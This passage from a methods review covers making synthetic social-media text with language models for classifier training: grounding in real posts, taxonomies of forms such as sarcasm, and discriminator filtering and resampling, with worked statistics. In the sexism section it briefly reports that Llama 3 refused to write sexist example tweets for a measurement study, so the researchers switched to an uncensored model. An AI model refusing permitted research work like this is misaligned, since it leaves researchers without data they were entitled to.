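Let z₁, …, zₙ be the real texts, and let k(x | z) be the probability that the model writes x when z is in the prompt. If the researcher generates equally many texts from each, the synthetic distribution is

q(x) = (1 ÷ n) Σ k(x | zᵢ),

a mixture of n distributions, each centred on one real text. If the model ignores the text in the prompt, all n are identical and the method is no better than simple prompting. If the model copies the text, q just redraws the original sample. Grounding is useful between these extremes, when the model changes the wording and details but keeps the subject. When the prompt contains several examples, each component is centred on a set of texts. Fifty texts make about 2.1 million different sets of five, but every set comes from the same fifty texts.

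The topics in q therefore depend on the texts supplied. Suppose 0.2% of real posts are about a particular subject. A random sample of 500 posts has about a 37% chance (0.998⁵⁰⁰) of including none of them, in which case the subject is missing from the synthetic data unless the model strays onto it. The sample also has about a 37% chance of including exactly one such post, which gives the subject the right share, and a 26% chance of including two or more, which at least doubles that share. Making 100 rewrites of each post instead of ten changes none of these probabilities. The researcher needs about 1,500 real posts for a 95% chance of including the subject. Rewrites of the same post are also correlated with it and with each other, which matters when a researcher combines real and synthetic text in one estimate.

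### Ten classification tasks

*Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of grounding across ten classification tasks. The team used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now several generations old, so the scores don't reflect current models. For each task, they generated 3,000 texts per label in two ways. In the zero-shot setting, which used no examples, the prompt gave the model a role, such as film critic, and asked for a text with a given label and length, regularly requesting something more diverse. In the few-shot setting, the prompt also included a few labelled real texts, drawn at random from a pool of 10% of the real training data, and told the model to imitate them without rewriting them. The team then trained classifiers on equal amounts of real and synthetic text and tested them on real texts.

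The subjectivity ranking comes from 54 crowd workers, who compared pairs of tasks and judged which was more objective, meaning that clear features of the text settle the label. The table gives the macro-F1 of BERT, a small language model often used for classification. The last six tasks are the ones workers considered most subjective.

| Task | Synthetic, no examples | Synthetic, with examples | The example pool alone | All real data |
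|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Relations between entities | 92.4% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Film reviews | 81.2% | 81.1% | 77.4% | 87.6% |
| Text-message spam | 93.8% | 94.3% | 98.2% | 97.2% |
| Emotions on Reddit | 72.7% | 81.9% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Ironic tweets | 63.4% | 81.5% | 67.3% | 72.2% |
| Emotions in tweets | 58.1% | 64.6% | 64.5% | 77.7% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 51.1% | 63.6% | 76.1% | 89.9% |
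| Financial sentiment | 48.2% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 83.2% |
| Humour | 56.0% | 86.9% | 94.8% | 97.0% |

Adding examples raised macro-F1 by 10.6 points on average. The gain averaged 16.6 points on the six subjective tasks and less than 2 on the other four. Real data remained 8 points ahead on average.

On seven of the ten tasks, however, a classifier trained directly on the example pool beat one trained on synthetic texts generated using the pool as a guide. For sarcastic headlines, the classifier trained on the pool's roughly 1,900 labelled texts scored 76.1%, against 63.6% for the one trained on synthetic data. A researcher who already has that many labelled texts should try training on them first.

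Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic data work worse for subjective tasks than for objective ones. A classifier trained on synthetic texts generated without real examples trailed one trained on real data by 5.5 points on the four objective tasks and by 27.4 on the subjective ones. The synthetic texts were also less diverse than the real ones, especially for subjective tasks. In a second experiment, crowd workers labelled 50 test texts per category. On eight of the ten tasks, the classifier trained on synthetic texts did better on the texts whose labels the workers agreed on.

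Part of this pattern may come from the datasets rather than from subjectivity. In the sarcasm data, every headline from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, counts as sarcastic and every headline from *HuffPost* as sincere. A classifier trained on real headlines can score 89.9% by learning the two outlets' house styles, which GPT-3.5 was unlikely to reproduce when asked for sarcasm. The humour data may have a similar problem. Crowd workers hardly agreed on the labels (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), yet BERT reached 97% after training on real examples, probably by using cues other than the ones people use to judge humour.

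Detecting irony in tweets is the only task on which synthetic data beat all the real data, by 9.3 points. RoBERTa, a similar classifier, showed the same margin. The training sets were the same size, and sampling error on the 784 test tweets is only about 3 points either way. Li and colleagues suggest that irony on social media is creative writing with few formal constraints, at which language models may rival people. That explanation fits poorly with the results for humour, where grounded text trailed real text by 10 points, and with the score of 63.4% on irony when the synthetic text was generated without real examples. GPT-3.5 scored only 61.1% when it labelled the tweets itself, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

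Noisy labels are a more plausible cause. Crowd workers' agreement on these tweets was close to chance (alpha of 0.03). The real training set had only 2,862 tweets, and many of their labels may depend on context missing from the text. A model that has seen a few examples can write tweets whose irony is obvious from the text alone, and such caricatures can still train a good classifier. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, for instance by relabelling the real tweets, so their result is weak evidence that synthetic text would outperform real text elsewhere.

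### Results from 2025 and 2026

Timoneda tested grounding on a common problem in political science, a category with too few labelled examples. He used 151 nostalgic sentences from European party manifestos and 1,049 others. With 50 of the nostalgic sentences, the classifier's F1 on that class was 0.471. Adding 101 synthetic sentences raised it to 0.851, higher than the 0.822 it reached with all 151 real ones. With 75 real and 76 synthetic sentences, it scored 0.829. The pattern was similar for international speeches by political leaders.

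Timoneda rightly treats a score above the real-data ceiling as a warning sign. With few originals, the synthetic texts resemble each other and their sources, so the classifier recognises them too easily. He recommends at least 75 originals, or 50 if researchers report a score reduced by 2% to 4%. But he measured performance by cross-validation, which can put a synthetic sentence in the training portion and one of its source sentences in the test portion. The match at 75 originals could therefore be partly due to the same inflation. A test on real sentences not used in generation would show whether it is.

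Grounding also doesn't remove the model's habits, because they affect its output whichever examples it is given. Tari and colleagues classified 31.6% of real Facebook posts about the 2022 US midterms as negative, but only 16.6% of the posts that GPT-4o wrote from Facebook examples. Real Reddit posts averaged 0.02 emojis, while GPT-4o's imitations averaged 0.39. When examples were chosen by topic, the output of each of three models had no counterpart for about 30 topics in the real election posts.

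Other studies find that grounding brings synthetic text closer to real text on some measures. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), showing models real users' tweets made the variety of the models' vocabulary closer to that of the users. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* reports that a detector could still recognise text from models fine-tuned on real posts, though less easily than prompted text. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) suggests comparing generated posts separately with the user's posts in the prompt and with that user's other posts. If the generated posts resemble only those in the prompt, the model is probably copying.

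### What grounding costs

Grounding requires real text, which the researcher may not have, so it mainly saves on labelling. Rewriting can't help researchers who have no access to the platform, but it can help those who have collected 1,500 posts and can't afford to label them, or who would find almost no sarcasm among them.

Grounding also poses a less obvious risk to privacy. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that synthetic data could let researchers study sensitive topics without collecting text from places where people are identifiable. Simple prompting does allow this, but grounding starts from such text, and sending a post to a commercial model discloses it to the provider. Stoltz and colleagues noted in January 2026 that OpenAI kept even deleted prompts for 30 days, and that researchers have more control over storage if they run a downloadable model on their own machines.

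The output can also reveal what was in the prompt. If a nurse posts about a mistake on a ward, a rewrite that changes the names but keeps the mistake, the shift and the patient's condition may still let colleagues identify the nurse. An instruction to change names and places, like Timoneda's, removes the obvious identifiers but leaves the other details of the story. Researchers can compare each synthetic text with its source and delete those that share long phrases or rare details. They can also use the texts only to train a classifier, but then they cannot share the corpus.

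Finally, grounded text inherits the biases of the sample, including any gaps that moderation or keyword searches left in the real posts. Researchers can correct some of this by choosing the real texts deliberately. Törnquist and Caulk (2024), in *Curating Grounded Synthetic Data with Global Perspectives for Equitable AI*, grouped news articles by topic, then limited the well-represented countries and included the rare ones. They ended with 5,049 articles on 73 topics. Such a sample is more diverse than the news but represents it less accurately. A researcher who knows the true share of each kind of post can instead generate more texts from the under-represented posts and fewer from the others, which replaces the equal weights 1 ÷ n in the mixture with unequal ones. If the sample lacks a kind of post entirely, reweighting cannot restore it, and the researcher has to collect more text or name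 the missing kind in the prompt.

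## Taxonomy-based generation

Grounding widens the range of topics, but a model can still use the same kind of sarcasm for all of them. When asked only for sarcasm, it tends to write the most obvious kind, a post that opens with "Oh" or "Wow". Taxonomy-based generation spreads the output across the different forms a construct can take. In Veselovsky and colleagues' procedure, the model first lists k ways a text can be sarcastic. For each text, the software then picks one of the k ways, and the model rewrites a real post in that form.

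A model could rewrite "Train late again, missed my meeting" as an understatement ("Two hours late, which is not ideal"), an overstatement ("Only the nine-hundredth delay this week") or a rhetorical question ("Who needs to get to work on time?"). ChatGPT sometimes named the form before writing the sentence. The team had to remove these mentions because a classifier could otherwise learn to rely on them.

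### A mixture over forms

Let πⱼ be the share of real sarcastic posts that take form j, and pⱼ(x) the distribution of posts within that form. Let wⱼ be the share of synthetic posts that the researcher requests in form j, and kⱼ(x) the distribution of what the model then writes. Within the sarcastic class, the real and synthetic distributions are

p(x) = Σ πⱼ pⱼ(x) and q(x) = Σ wⱼ kⱼ(x),

and the total variation distance between them obeys

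TV(p, q) ≤ TV(π, w) + Σ πⱼ TV(pⱼ, kⱼ).

TV(π, w) measures mistakes in the list and its weights, and the sum measures how far the model's text for each form differs from real text in that form. If every post has exactly one form and the model always writes the form requested, TV(p, q) is also at least TV(π, w), so better text within each form cannot make up for mistakes in the list or its weights.

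A form missing from the taxonomy gets a weight of zero. If the missing forms make up 15% of real sarcasm, the total variation distance (TV) between synthetic and real sarcasm is at least 0.15, however well the model writes the other forms. If the taxonomy includes a form that nobody uses, TV is at least the weight given to that form.

Poor synthetic examples of a form often come from prompts that only name it. Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, define irony as a remark that contradicts the state of affairs without obviously criticising an addressee. *X-PuDu at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022), by a team that competed on the same data, describes it as something happening that is the opposite of what people expected. A model given the second definition might write a sincere report of a fire station burning down, which would not fit the first. The prompt therefore needs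 a definition and preferably an example.

### Correcting the weights

The dataset of Abu Farha and colleagues shows how much the weights matter. Twitter users supplied their own sarcastic tweets, and a trained annotator sorted them into six categories that Leggitt and Gibbs proposed in 2000. One category is also called sarcasm, in the narrow sense of a remark that contradicts the facts and criticises an addressee. A tweet can have more than one label, so the 867 sarcastic tweets in the training set have 1,044 labels.

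| Form | Training labels | Share | Test labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (narrow sense) | 713 | 68.3% | 180 | 66.4% |
| Irony | 155 | 14.8% | 20 | 7.4% |
| Rhetorical question | 101 | 9.7% | 11 | 4.1% |
| Overstatement | 40 | 3.8% | 10 | 3.7% |
| Satire | 25 | 2.4% | 49 | 18.1% |
| Understatement | 10 | 1.0% | 1 | 0.4% |

Suppose a researcher gives each form the same weight, 16.7%, and treats each label as one post. Only narrow sarcasm has a larger real share, so TV(π, w) = 0.683 − 0.167 = 0.516. Even if the model wrote flawless posts in every form, a discriminator that recognised the forms could tell real posts from synthetic ones 76% of the time.

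The remedy is to request the forms in their real proportions, which for 1,000 texts means 683 of narrow sarcasm, 148 of irony, 97 rhetorical questions, 38 overstatements, 24 of satire and 10 understatements. A researcher who has generated 1,000 texts in equal amounts could discard the surplus, but only about 244 would remain. Keeping all of them and weighting each by πⱼ ÷ wⱼ, its form's real share divided by its generated share, retains more information. Each narrowly sarcastic text then counts 4.1 times and each understatement 0.06 times, and the set is about as informative as 333 texts in the right proportions.

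Weights matter even when the texts only train a classifier. Suppose that a tenth of ordinary posts are questions and that the classes are balanced. With the real weights, a question is sarcastic 49% of the time, so the question form barely helps to identify sarcasm. With equal weights the figure is 62.5%, and the classifier learns to treat questions as a sign of sarcasm. But equal weights also give it 167 understatements to learn from instead of 10. Generating equal amounts and then applying the real weights in training keeps the extra examples without distorting the proportions. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that sampling the forms uniformly may be why their taxonomy did worse than plain grounding.

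The corrected weights are still approximate. Narrow sarcasm and irony together have 868 labels in the training set, one more than the number of tweets, and exactly 200 for the test set's 200 sarcastic texts. The annotator seems to have given nearly every text one of those two labels and used the other four as additional labels. A better generator would draw combinations, such as an ironic overstatement, as often as they occur. The definitions also conflict, because sarcasm contradicts the state of affairs and understatement does not, yet Abu Farha and colleagues say that a text can be both.

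Weights are also specific to the setting they come from. For the test set, participants wrote sarcastic texts on the spot instead of supplying old tweets, and satire rose from 2.4% of labels to 18.1%. The training weights are still much closer to the test mix than equal weights are, at a distance of 0.16 compared with 0.51.

### Asking a model for the list

In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT which attributes matter in deciding the topic of a news article. People chose subtopic, length, writing style and location as the best answers, then chose possible values for each from ChatGPT's suggestions. Each prompt combined values at random, for example an investigative piece of 30 to 80 words about defence spending in North America. The generated text is a mixture with one component per combination, or 600 components for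 each news topic.

The team compared this method with simple prompts on four datasets with 23 to 50 topics each. Classifiers trained on the attributed texts had F1 scores 6 to 9 points higher. They slightly beat classifiers trained on real text for *New York Times* articles, 82.3% to 81.0%, but trailed by 15 to 20 points on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and Stack Exchange questions. Part of the gain came from removing ambiguous values, which raised F1 by 1 to 4 points. For example, ChatGPT had proposed the effect of tariffs on manufacturers as a subtopic of "economy", but it fits "international business" equally well. These results are limited to topics, which are easier to list than forms of sarcasm.

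More varied synthetic text can be less faithful to the real data, however. A classifier placed 68% of the news stories generated with simple prompts in North America and 0.69% in Africa, whereas attributed prompts spread the stories fairly evenly across regions. Yu and colleagues treat the imbalance as a bias, but the 100 real articles they labelled by hand also leaned heavily towards North America. The balanced stories may make a fairer training set, but they match the newspaper's regional coverage less closely.

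Random combinations also ignore correlations between real attributes. If half the posts on a forum are short jokes and half are long complaints, drawing length and type independently gives the right share of each. But half the synthetic posts are then long jokes or short complaints, which nobody there writes, and the total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions is 0.5. *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) replaces explicit constraints with a method borrowed from genetic algorithms, which recombines and mutates the attributes of texts.

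Researchers can also compare a model's list with an expert's. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) describes Simula, which expands a short description of a dataset into trees of categories and subcategories. For each entry, the model proposes subcategories several times, and a separate call then adds, removes and merges entries. The team tested Simula with Gemini 2.5 Flash on six subjects that already had expert taxonomies. For conceptual subjects, such as types of harm, Simula's lists included 78% of the experts' entries, compared with 50% for lists from a single prompt. Under both methods, 97% of the entries were relevant, and Simula added almost as many relevant new entries as the experts had listed.

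Asking once for "the kinds of sarcasm" is the weaker method, and its main fault is that it leaves out categories. Even the better method missed about a fifth of the experts' entries. Omissions compound in a tree because a missing branch also removes everything below it. If each level misses 10% of the entries under the branches that remain, the third level has about 73% of the entries it should.

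Davidson and colleagues also sorted real datasets into Simula's taxonomies. The real data almost always covered fewer categories than the synthetic data, and the team infers that real data miss large parts of the subject. That inference is reasonable for their tasks, which included mathematics problems and law examinations. In a study of what people write, though, a category may be empty because people rarely say such things, and filling it would then make the data less faithful.

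Simula has the model check whether each text meets its requirements. The check rejected 2% to 9% of items on four tasks and 61% on the law questions, which the generating model answered correctly only 57% of the time. Such checks can remove poor examples of a form, but they can also change the proportions of the forms. If the model generates equal numbers of overstatements and understatements, and the check rejects 10% of the overstatements and 60% of the understatements, the remaining texts will have nine overstatements for every four understatements. Researchers should replace each rejected text with another of the same form.

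### Taking the list from theory

Social scientists often already have a taxonomy in a codebook, a survey scale or a body of research. *Socially Aware Synthetic Data Generation for Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2024) uses 14 factors from the psychological literature, including depression, unemployment, bullying, bereavement and racism. The prompt asked for texts at different levels of risk on every factor, so that a text's subject would not reveal its label.

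Including the factors when generating text with Llama 2 raised a classifier's F1 on real Reddit data by 10 points. Classifiers trained on the pooled factor-based texts from three models scored 0.82, within the range of 0.75 to 0.87 for classifiers trained on real data. The test set has only 172 users, so each score is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Two annotators checked a tenth of the synthetic texts and changed 11% of the labels, so a good list of factors evidently does not guarantee that each text is a good example.

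Birkenmaier, Roth and Sen (2024), in *From Measurement Instruments to Data*, tested more directly whether theory helps by comparing prompts that included it with prompts that gave only the label. For political topics, the theory came from the subtopics in the codebook of the Manifesto Project, which codes party manifestos. "Fabric of society", for instance, includes support for traditional morality, which the codebook describes in detail. Among classifiers trained only on synthetic text, those based on the codebook had macro-F1 scores 0.12 to 0.14 higher than those based on labels alone, on British manifestos and New Zealand parliamentary speeches. The best of them still scored 0.52 on the manifestos, compared with 0.64 for one trained on real sentences.

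For sexism, the team used survey items grouped into four dimensions, such as stereotypes and the denial of inequality, and theory made no consistent difference. One reason may be that survey items are written for respondents to agree or disagree with and don't read like tweets. Another may be that the list covered only the sexist class. Nobody can list every way of not being sexist, so a taxonomy usually leaves the non-sexist half of the training data unchanged. The standard Llama 3 model also refused to write sexist tweets, so the team switched to an uncensored version. If a model refused only the harshest forms, the problem would be harder to notice, because the list would look complete even though the texts lacked those forms.

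Theory can also suggest kinds of text that a model would not generate unprompted. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes DeepSuiMind, a dataset of posts generated using frameworks from cognitive psychology to imply suicidal thoughts without stating them. In other work, researchers want to measure the categories themselves. *SynSym* (2026) generates text for individual psychiatric symptoms, several of which can apply to one post, whereas most earlier work only detected whether a disorder was present.

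### Taking the list from real posts

A sample of real text shows which forms occur and how often, but it must be large to reliably include rare forms. Understatements make up about 1.2% of the sarcastic tweets in the SemEval training set, so a researcher needs about 260 sarcastic tweets for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 1% of posts are sarcastic, finding that many requires reading about 26,000 posts.

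Lists drawn from theory can differ greatly from lists drawn from posts. In a follow-up study, *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025) reviewed 51 psychological studies and listed 23 risk factors. They had already run a topic model, which groups similar texts without preset categories, on three sets of Reddit posts. Only 13 of the factors turned up in any of the sets. Racism appeared in 17 of 2,050 posts in one set and in none of the roughly 500 posts in each of the others. Topic models can overlook specialised subjects, so the posts may have contained some of the missing factors.

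The team regards the gaps as a flaw in social media data, which may under-represent the people most affected, and generated text to fill them. The resulting data deliberately departs from the real distribution, which is defensible for a tool meant to find people at risk. Adding the synthetic posts raised F1 from 0.87 to 0.91 on real posts, but the real test set was a fifth of a 490-post dataset, so the gain amounts to a handful of posts. F1 rose much more on a synthetic test set, from 0.70 to 0.90, but that mostly shows the classifier had learned to recognise text generated from a similar list.

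### Forms that nobody listed

A researcher who chooses the categories in advance also defines the construct. In the case of sarcasm, Majer and colleagues note that linguists have no agreed definition of sarcasm or irony and no consistent way to tell them apart. According to *Creating and Characterizing a Diverse Corpus of Sarcasm in Dialogue* (2017), Gibbs studied 62 conversations between friends and counted jocularity, or humorous teasing, as a form of irony. The six categories in the SemEval data do not include jocularity.

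If a researcher trained a classifier on posts generated from those six categories and ran it on a platform where friends tease each other constantly, it would probably miss much of the teasing. The researcher might then conclude that sarcasm there is mostly hostile. Nothing in the synthetic data could contradict this, and real test data might not either if annotators had to sort posts into the same six categories. *iSarcasm* (2019), an earlier dataset with the same six, excluded tweets that a linguist had put in a seventh category, "invalid", because the writers' explanations were unclear or unjustified. Some of those tweets may not have been sarcastic, but others could have belonged to a form of sarcasm that the theory had missed.

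The best reply is that simple prompting also relies on a list, but one that is implicit in the model's parameters, with weightings that nobody has written down. Other researchers can inspect a published list, dispute or add entries, and generate the data again. Ghanadian and colleagues, for example, added five factors to their original 14.

But they found the five in the literature, and reading more theory turns up only forms that theorists have already named. Finding any others requires real text. In one of their Reddit datasets, topics that match a listed factor account for 261 of 490 posts, so any unlisted factor would have to be among the other 229. For sarcasm, annotators could mark the sarcastic posts in a random sample without seeing the list, then try to assign each one to a listed form. If they marked 100 posts and all of them fit, the researcher could be 95% confident that unlisted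 forms make up no more than about 3% of sarcasm on that platform. If several did not fit, the list would need another entry.

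## Filtering with a real-versus-synthetic classifier

Filtering removes unrealistic texts after the model has written them, without changing the prompt as grounding and taxonomies do. The researcher trains a discriminator on real and synthetic texts, uses it to estimate the probability that each synthetic text is real, and discards the texts with low scores. Like grounding, the method needs real text but no labels.

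Veselovsky and colleagues added a filter because some of ChatGPT's habits, such as opening with "Oh", appeared in only one class, so a classifier could learn to detect those habits instead of sarcasm. They trained BERT to tell real tweets from the first text ChatGPT wrote for each prompt, then used it to score the whole grounded dataset and discarded the texts it rated as probably synthetic. The filter may have been less reliable on the later texts for each prompt, since these tended to be more varied than the first.

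### An older filter that checks labels

Filtering was already common in research on augmentation, the practice of adding synthetic texts to a small set of real labelled ones. In *Do Not Have Enough Data?*, Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned GPT-2 on a few labelled sentences and had it write ten times as many sentences per class as they needed. They also trained an ordinary classifier on the same real sentences. Among the synthetic sentences that this classifier gave the intended label, they kept those with the highest confidence.

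With five real examples per class, the procedure raised BERT's accuracy from 53.3% to 75.7% on airline queries, from 60.3% to 64.3% on general-knowledge questions and from 67.2% to 68.6% on customer-support messages. The team attributes the large gain on airline queries to the extra examples for rare classes. These gains come from the whole procedure, so they do not show how much the filter contributed.

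This filter tests whether a text has the right label, whereas a discriminator tests whether a person might have written it. Sarcasm too exaggerated for anyone to post could pass the label check with high confidence and fail the discriminator. A realistic but sincere complaint that the model generated as sarcasm could fail the label check and pass the discriminator.

### From a score to a ratio

Suppose the discriminator's training data contain equal numbers of real texts, drawn from p, and synthetic texts, drawn from q. The probability that a given copy of a text x is real is then

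D(x) = p(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x)).

An ideal discriminator outputs exactly this number. Rearranging gives

D(x) ÷ (1 − D(x)) = p(x) ÷ q(x).

A score of 0.8 therefore means that the text is four times as likely among real posts as among the model's, and a score of 0.2 means it is a quarter as likely. If the training data are unbalanced, the left-hand side also contains the ratio of real to synthetic texts. With 2,000 real and 10,000 synthetic texts, a text that is equally likely in both distributions scores only 0.17, so a cutoff of 0.5 would discard it.

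The obvious use of the score is a fixed cut-off. The alternative is rejection sampling, an old statistical method that Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, applied to image generators. The software keeps each synthetic text at random, with probability

p(x) ÷ (M × q(x)),

where M is the largest value of p(x) ÷ q(x). Texts that the model writes too often survive less often, but some of them do survive.

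The two rules give different results on a hypothetical platform with three forms of sarcasm. In this example, the synthetic texts within each form are flawless, and only the share of each form is wrong.

| Form | Real share | Synthetic share | Ideal score | After a cut-off at 0.5 | After resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamations ("Oh, great") | 10% | 70% | 0.125 | 0% | 14% |
| Rhetorical questions | 60% | 30% | 0.67 | 100% | 86% |
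| Understatements | 30% | 0% | none generated | 0% | 0% |
| Total variation distance from real | 0 | 0.6 | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The cut-off deletes every exclamation, although a tenth of real sarcasm takes that form. Resampling uses the ratios, which are 1/7 for exclamations and 2 for rhetorical questions, so M is 2. From a set of 1,000 texts, it keeps all 300 questions and one in 14 of the 700 exclamations, or about 50. This leaves 350 texts, compared with 300 after the cut-off, and the distribution is closer to the real one because exclamations and questions are in their true proportion of one to six.

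Neither rule can produce an understatement, so the distance cannot fall below 0.3 unless the researcher changes the prompt.

A cut-off can even make a good generator's output less like the real data. Suppose that real posts are 49% exclamations and 51% questions, while the model writes 51% exclamations and 49% questions, a distance of only 0.02. An ideal discriminator scores exclamations at 0.49 and questions at 0.51, so a cut-off at 0.5 removes all the exclamations, about half the dataset, and raises the distance to 0.49. Azadi and colleagues point out that a threshold does not recover the real distribution, because texts that the generator overproduces should still appear sometimes. In their illustration, thresholding under-represents the tails of the distribution, which for text would be the unusual posts.

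### Why resampling is hard with real text

Resampling can discard almost all of the synthetic texts. The average acceptance rate is at most 1 ÷ M, so if even one text is 10,000 times as probable among real posts as among synthetic ones, the researcher can keep at most one text in 10,000 on average. When Azadi and colleagues applied the formula to an image generator, 98.9% of the images had an acceptance probability below 1 in 10,000. They added an adjustable constant that raised the probabilities but made the match inexact. The adjusted method still improved standard scores for image quality.

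*Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (Verine, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) derives the best rule for a researcher who can discard only a certain share of the texts. The rule multiplies every acceptance probability by the same constant and caps the result at 1. In the example with three forms, a researcher who wants to keep half the texts would use a constant of 4. All 300 questions would survive, as before, along with 200 exclamations instead of 50. The total variation distance would still be 0.3, but the ratio of exclamations to questions would be four times the true ratio.

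Instead of resampling, a researcher can keep all the texts and weight each by D ÷ (1 − D), as with the forms in a taxonomy. In the example, the weights are 1/7 and 2, and the 1,000 weighted texts are about as informative as 404 unweighted ones in the right proportions, compared with the 350 left after resampling. *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Schindler and Ruz, 2026) instead scores each synthetic text by its distance from real examples of its class in an embedding space, selects the closer texts and converts their scores into training weights. Across 13 datasets, this method beat SMOTE, an older technique that interpolates between existing examples, by 2.61 percentage points. That margin reflects the language model's text as well as the filter.

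Both resampling and weighting by D ÷ (1 − D) depend on accurate ratios, but when two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate p ÷ q poorly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In one demonstration, they fitted a classifier with a single adjustable parameter to 10,000 samples, and the estimate was still far from the correct value. Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

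Rhodes and colleagues found that classifier estimates of p ÷ q become unreliable when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p ÷ q) over real data, exceeds about 20. Text can easily reach that level because small differences add up over a post. For 40-token posts, the divergence reaches 20 if each token is, on a geometric average, about 1.65 times as probable under the real distribution as under the model's. When synthetic text is highly detectable, classifier scores are therefore better for ranking texts than for setting acceptance probabilities.

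Resampling has worked on text when the real and synthetic distributions were closer. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) gave a language model the first 120 tokens of a book or news passage and had it write the next 40 several times. They drew one of the continuations at random, with probabilities based on the scores of a discriminator trained to tell human continuations from the model's. Human raters preferred the results to those of the language model alone. The method's mathematical guarantee requires that the model be able to write everything that people write, and the missing understatements violate that condition.

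### Choosing settings instead of texts

A discriminator can also help researchers choose generation settings before they have a dataset to filter. In a 2023 preprint, Halterman used one to find which of 56 combinations of settings produced the most realistic tweets about the war in Ukraine. He generated the tweets with GPT-2, whose original training data predate the invasion, after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 tweets from four accounts that reported on the fighting. The best settings included a temperature of 1.5, well above the usual value of 1.

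To test whether more realistic tweets were also more useful, Halterman annotated 1,600 tweets by hand, marking every named weapon, such as the Bayraktar TB2 drone. Of these, 600 were synthetic tweets from the chosen settings, 600 were synthetic tweets from untuned settings, and 400 were real tweets, half of which he reserved for testing. Because he labelled all of them by hand, differences in the results reflect the texts rather than the labels.

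The two published versions of the study give different figures.

| | 2023 preprint | 2025 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator accuracy across the 56 settings | 0.64 to 0.98 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Untuned synthetic tweets needed to match 200 real ones | 500 | 300 |
| Tuned synthetic tweets needed to match 200 real ones | 300 | 200 |

In the preprint, a tuned synthetic tweet was worth two-thirds of a real one. In the journal version, Halterman found that tuned tweets could match an equal number of real ones, though he still describes an extra synthetic tweet as less informative than an extra real one. Tuning helped in both versions, but the change in the figures suggests that the exact ratio is uncertain. The lowest of the 56 classifier accuracies also probably makes the synthetic tweets look slightly more realistic than they are, because it partly reflects luck. A researcher can correct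 for this by generating a new batch with the settings that produced it and testing again.

Tuning the settings has an advantage over filtering because it changes what the model writes. A higher temperature can bring in forms that were almost absent before, whereas a filter can only select from text the model has already generated. Tuning also discards no usable text, but it acts on the whole output at once, so it cannot remove a particular bad tweet. Researchers can use both, first choosing the settings and then weighting the texts.

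### Choosing among twenty replies

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of selection on social media text in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) write one-sentence replies to real posts, in the style of particular users. Eight of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth, a version of Llama 3.1, had 70 billion. The real replies came from 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum and 59 Bluesky accounts that each combined similar users, with 20 replies per user or combined account.

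The team first gave each model a description of the user that GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies. A BERT discriminator trained on equal numbers of human and synthetic replies was at least 85% accurate for every model and platform. Text from models without instruction tuning was the hardest to detect, which fits the evidence that tuning makes text more uniform. The largest model's text was no harder to detect than that of the small ones.

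Pagan and colleagues then added to the prompt in stages:

- The description of the user made little difference compared with a bare request for a reply, and for some models made detection easier.
- Ten of the user's own replies lowered the discriminator's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
- Related earlier posts by the user lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
- Fine-tuning on real replies had mixed effects. It helped some instruction-tuned models but often made the others easier to detect.

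With the best combination for each model, accuracy typically fell by about 10 points. The team then had each model write 20 replies to every post and tried two ways of picking one. The first picked the reply most likely to pass as human, according to a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on features such as word count, punctuation, emojis, sentiment and toxicity. The second picked the reply closest in meaning to what the user actually wrote, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

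Selecting for human style usually lowered the BERT discriminator's accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points. After optimisation, detection was 70% to 80% accurate, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.4 to 0.6. Selecting for meaning had an inconsistent effect on detection, but it made the replies much more similar to the real ones.

| Platform | Median similarity, user description only | Best prompt, chosen for human style | Best prompt, chosen for meaning |
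|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Pagan and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between sounding human and saying what humans say, but their results suggest that the two qualities are nearly unrelated, so selecting for one does little for the other. Selecting for realism and selecting for meaning picked the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, and picking at random would give 5%. If the two qualities were opposed, the overlap should be below chance. Most of the loss in similarity occurred when the team improved the prompts, before any selection.

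The similarity scores are also hard to interpret without a human benchmark, because two people who reply to the same post often say different things. A synthetic reply can be plausible without resembling the one a particular user wrote. Researchers also cannot select for meaning in practice, since that requires the real reply that the synthetic one is supposed to replace.

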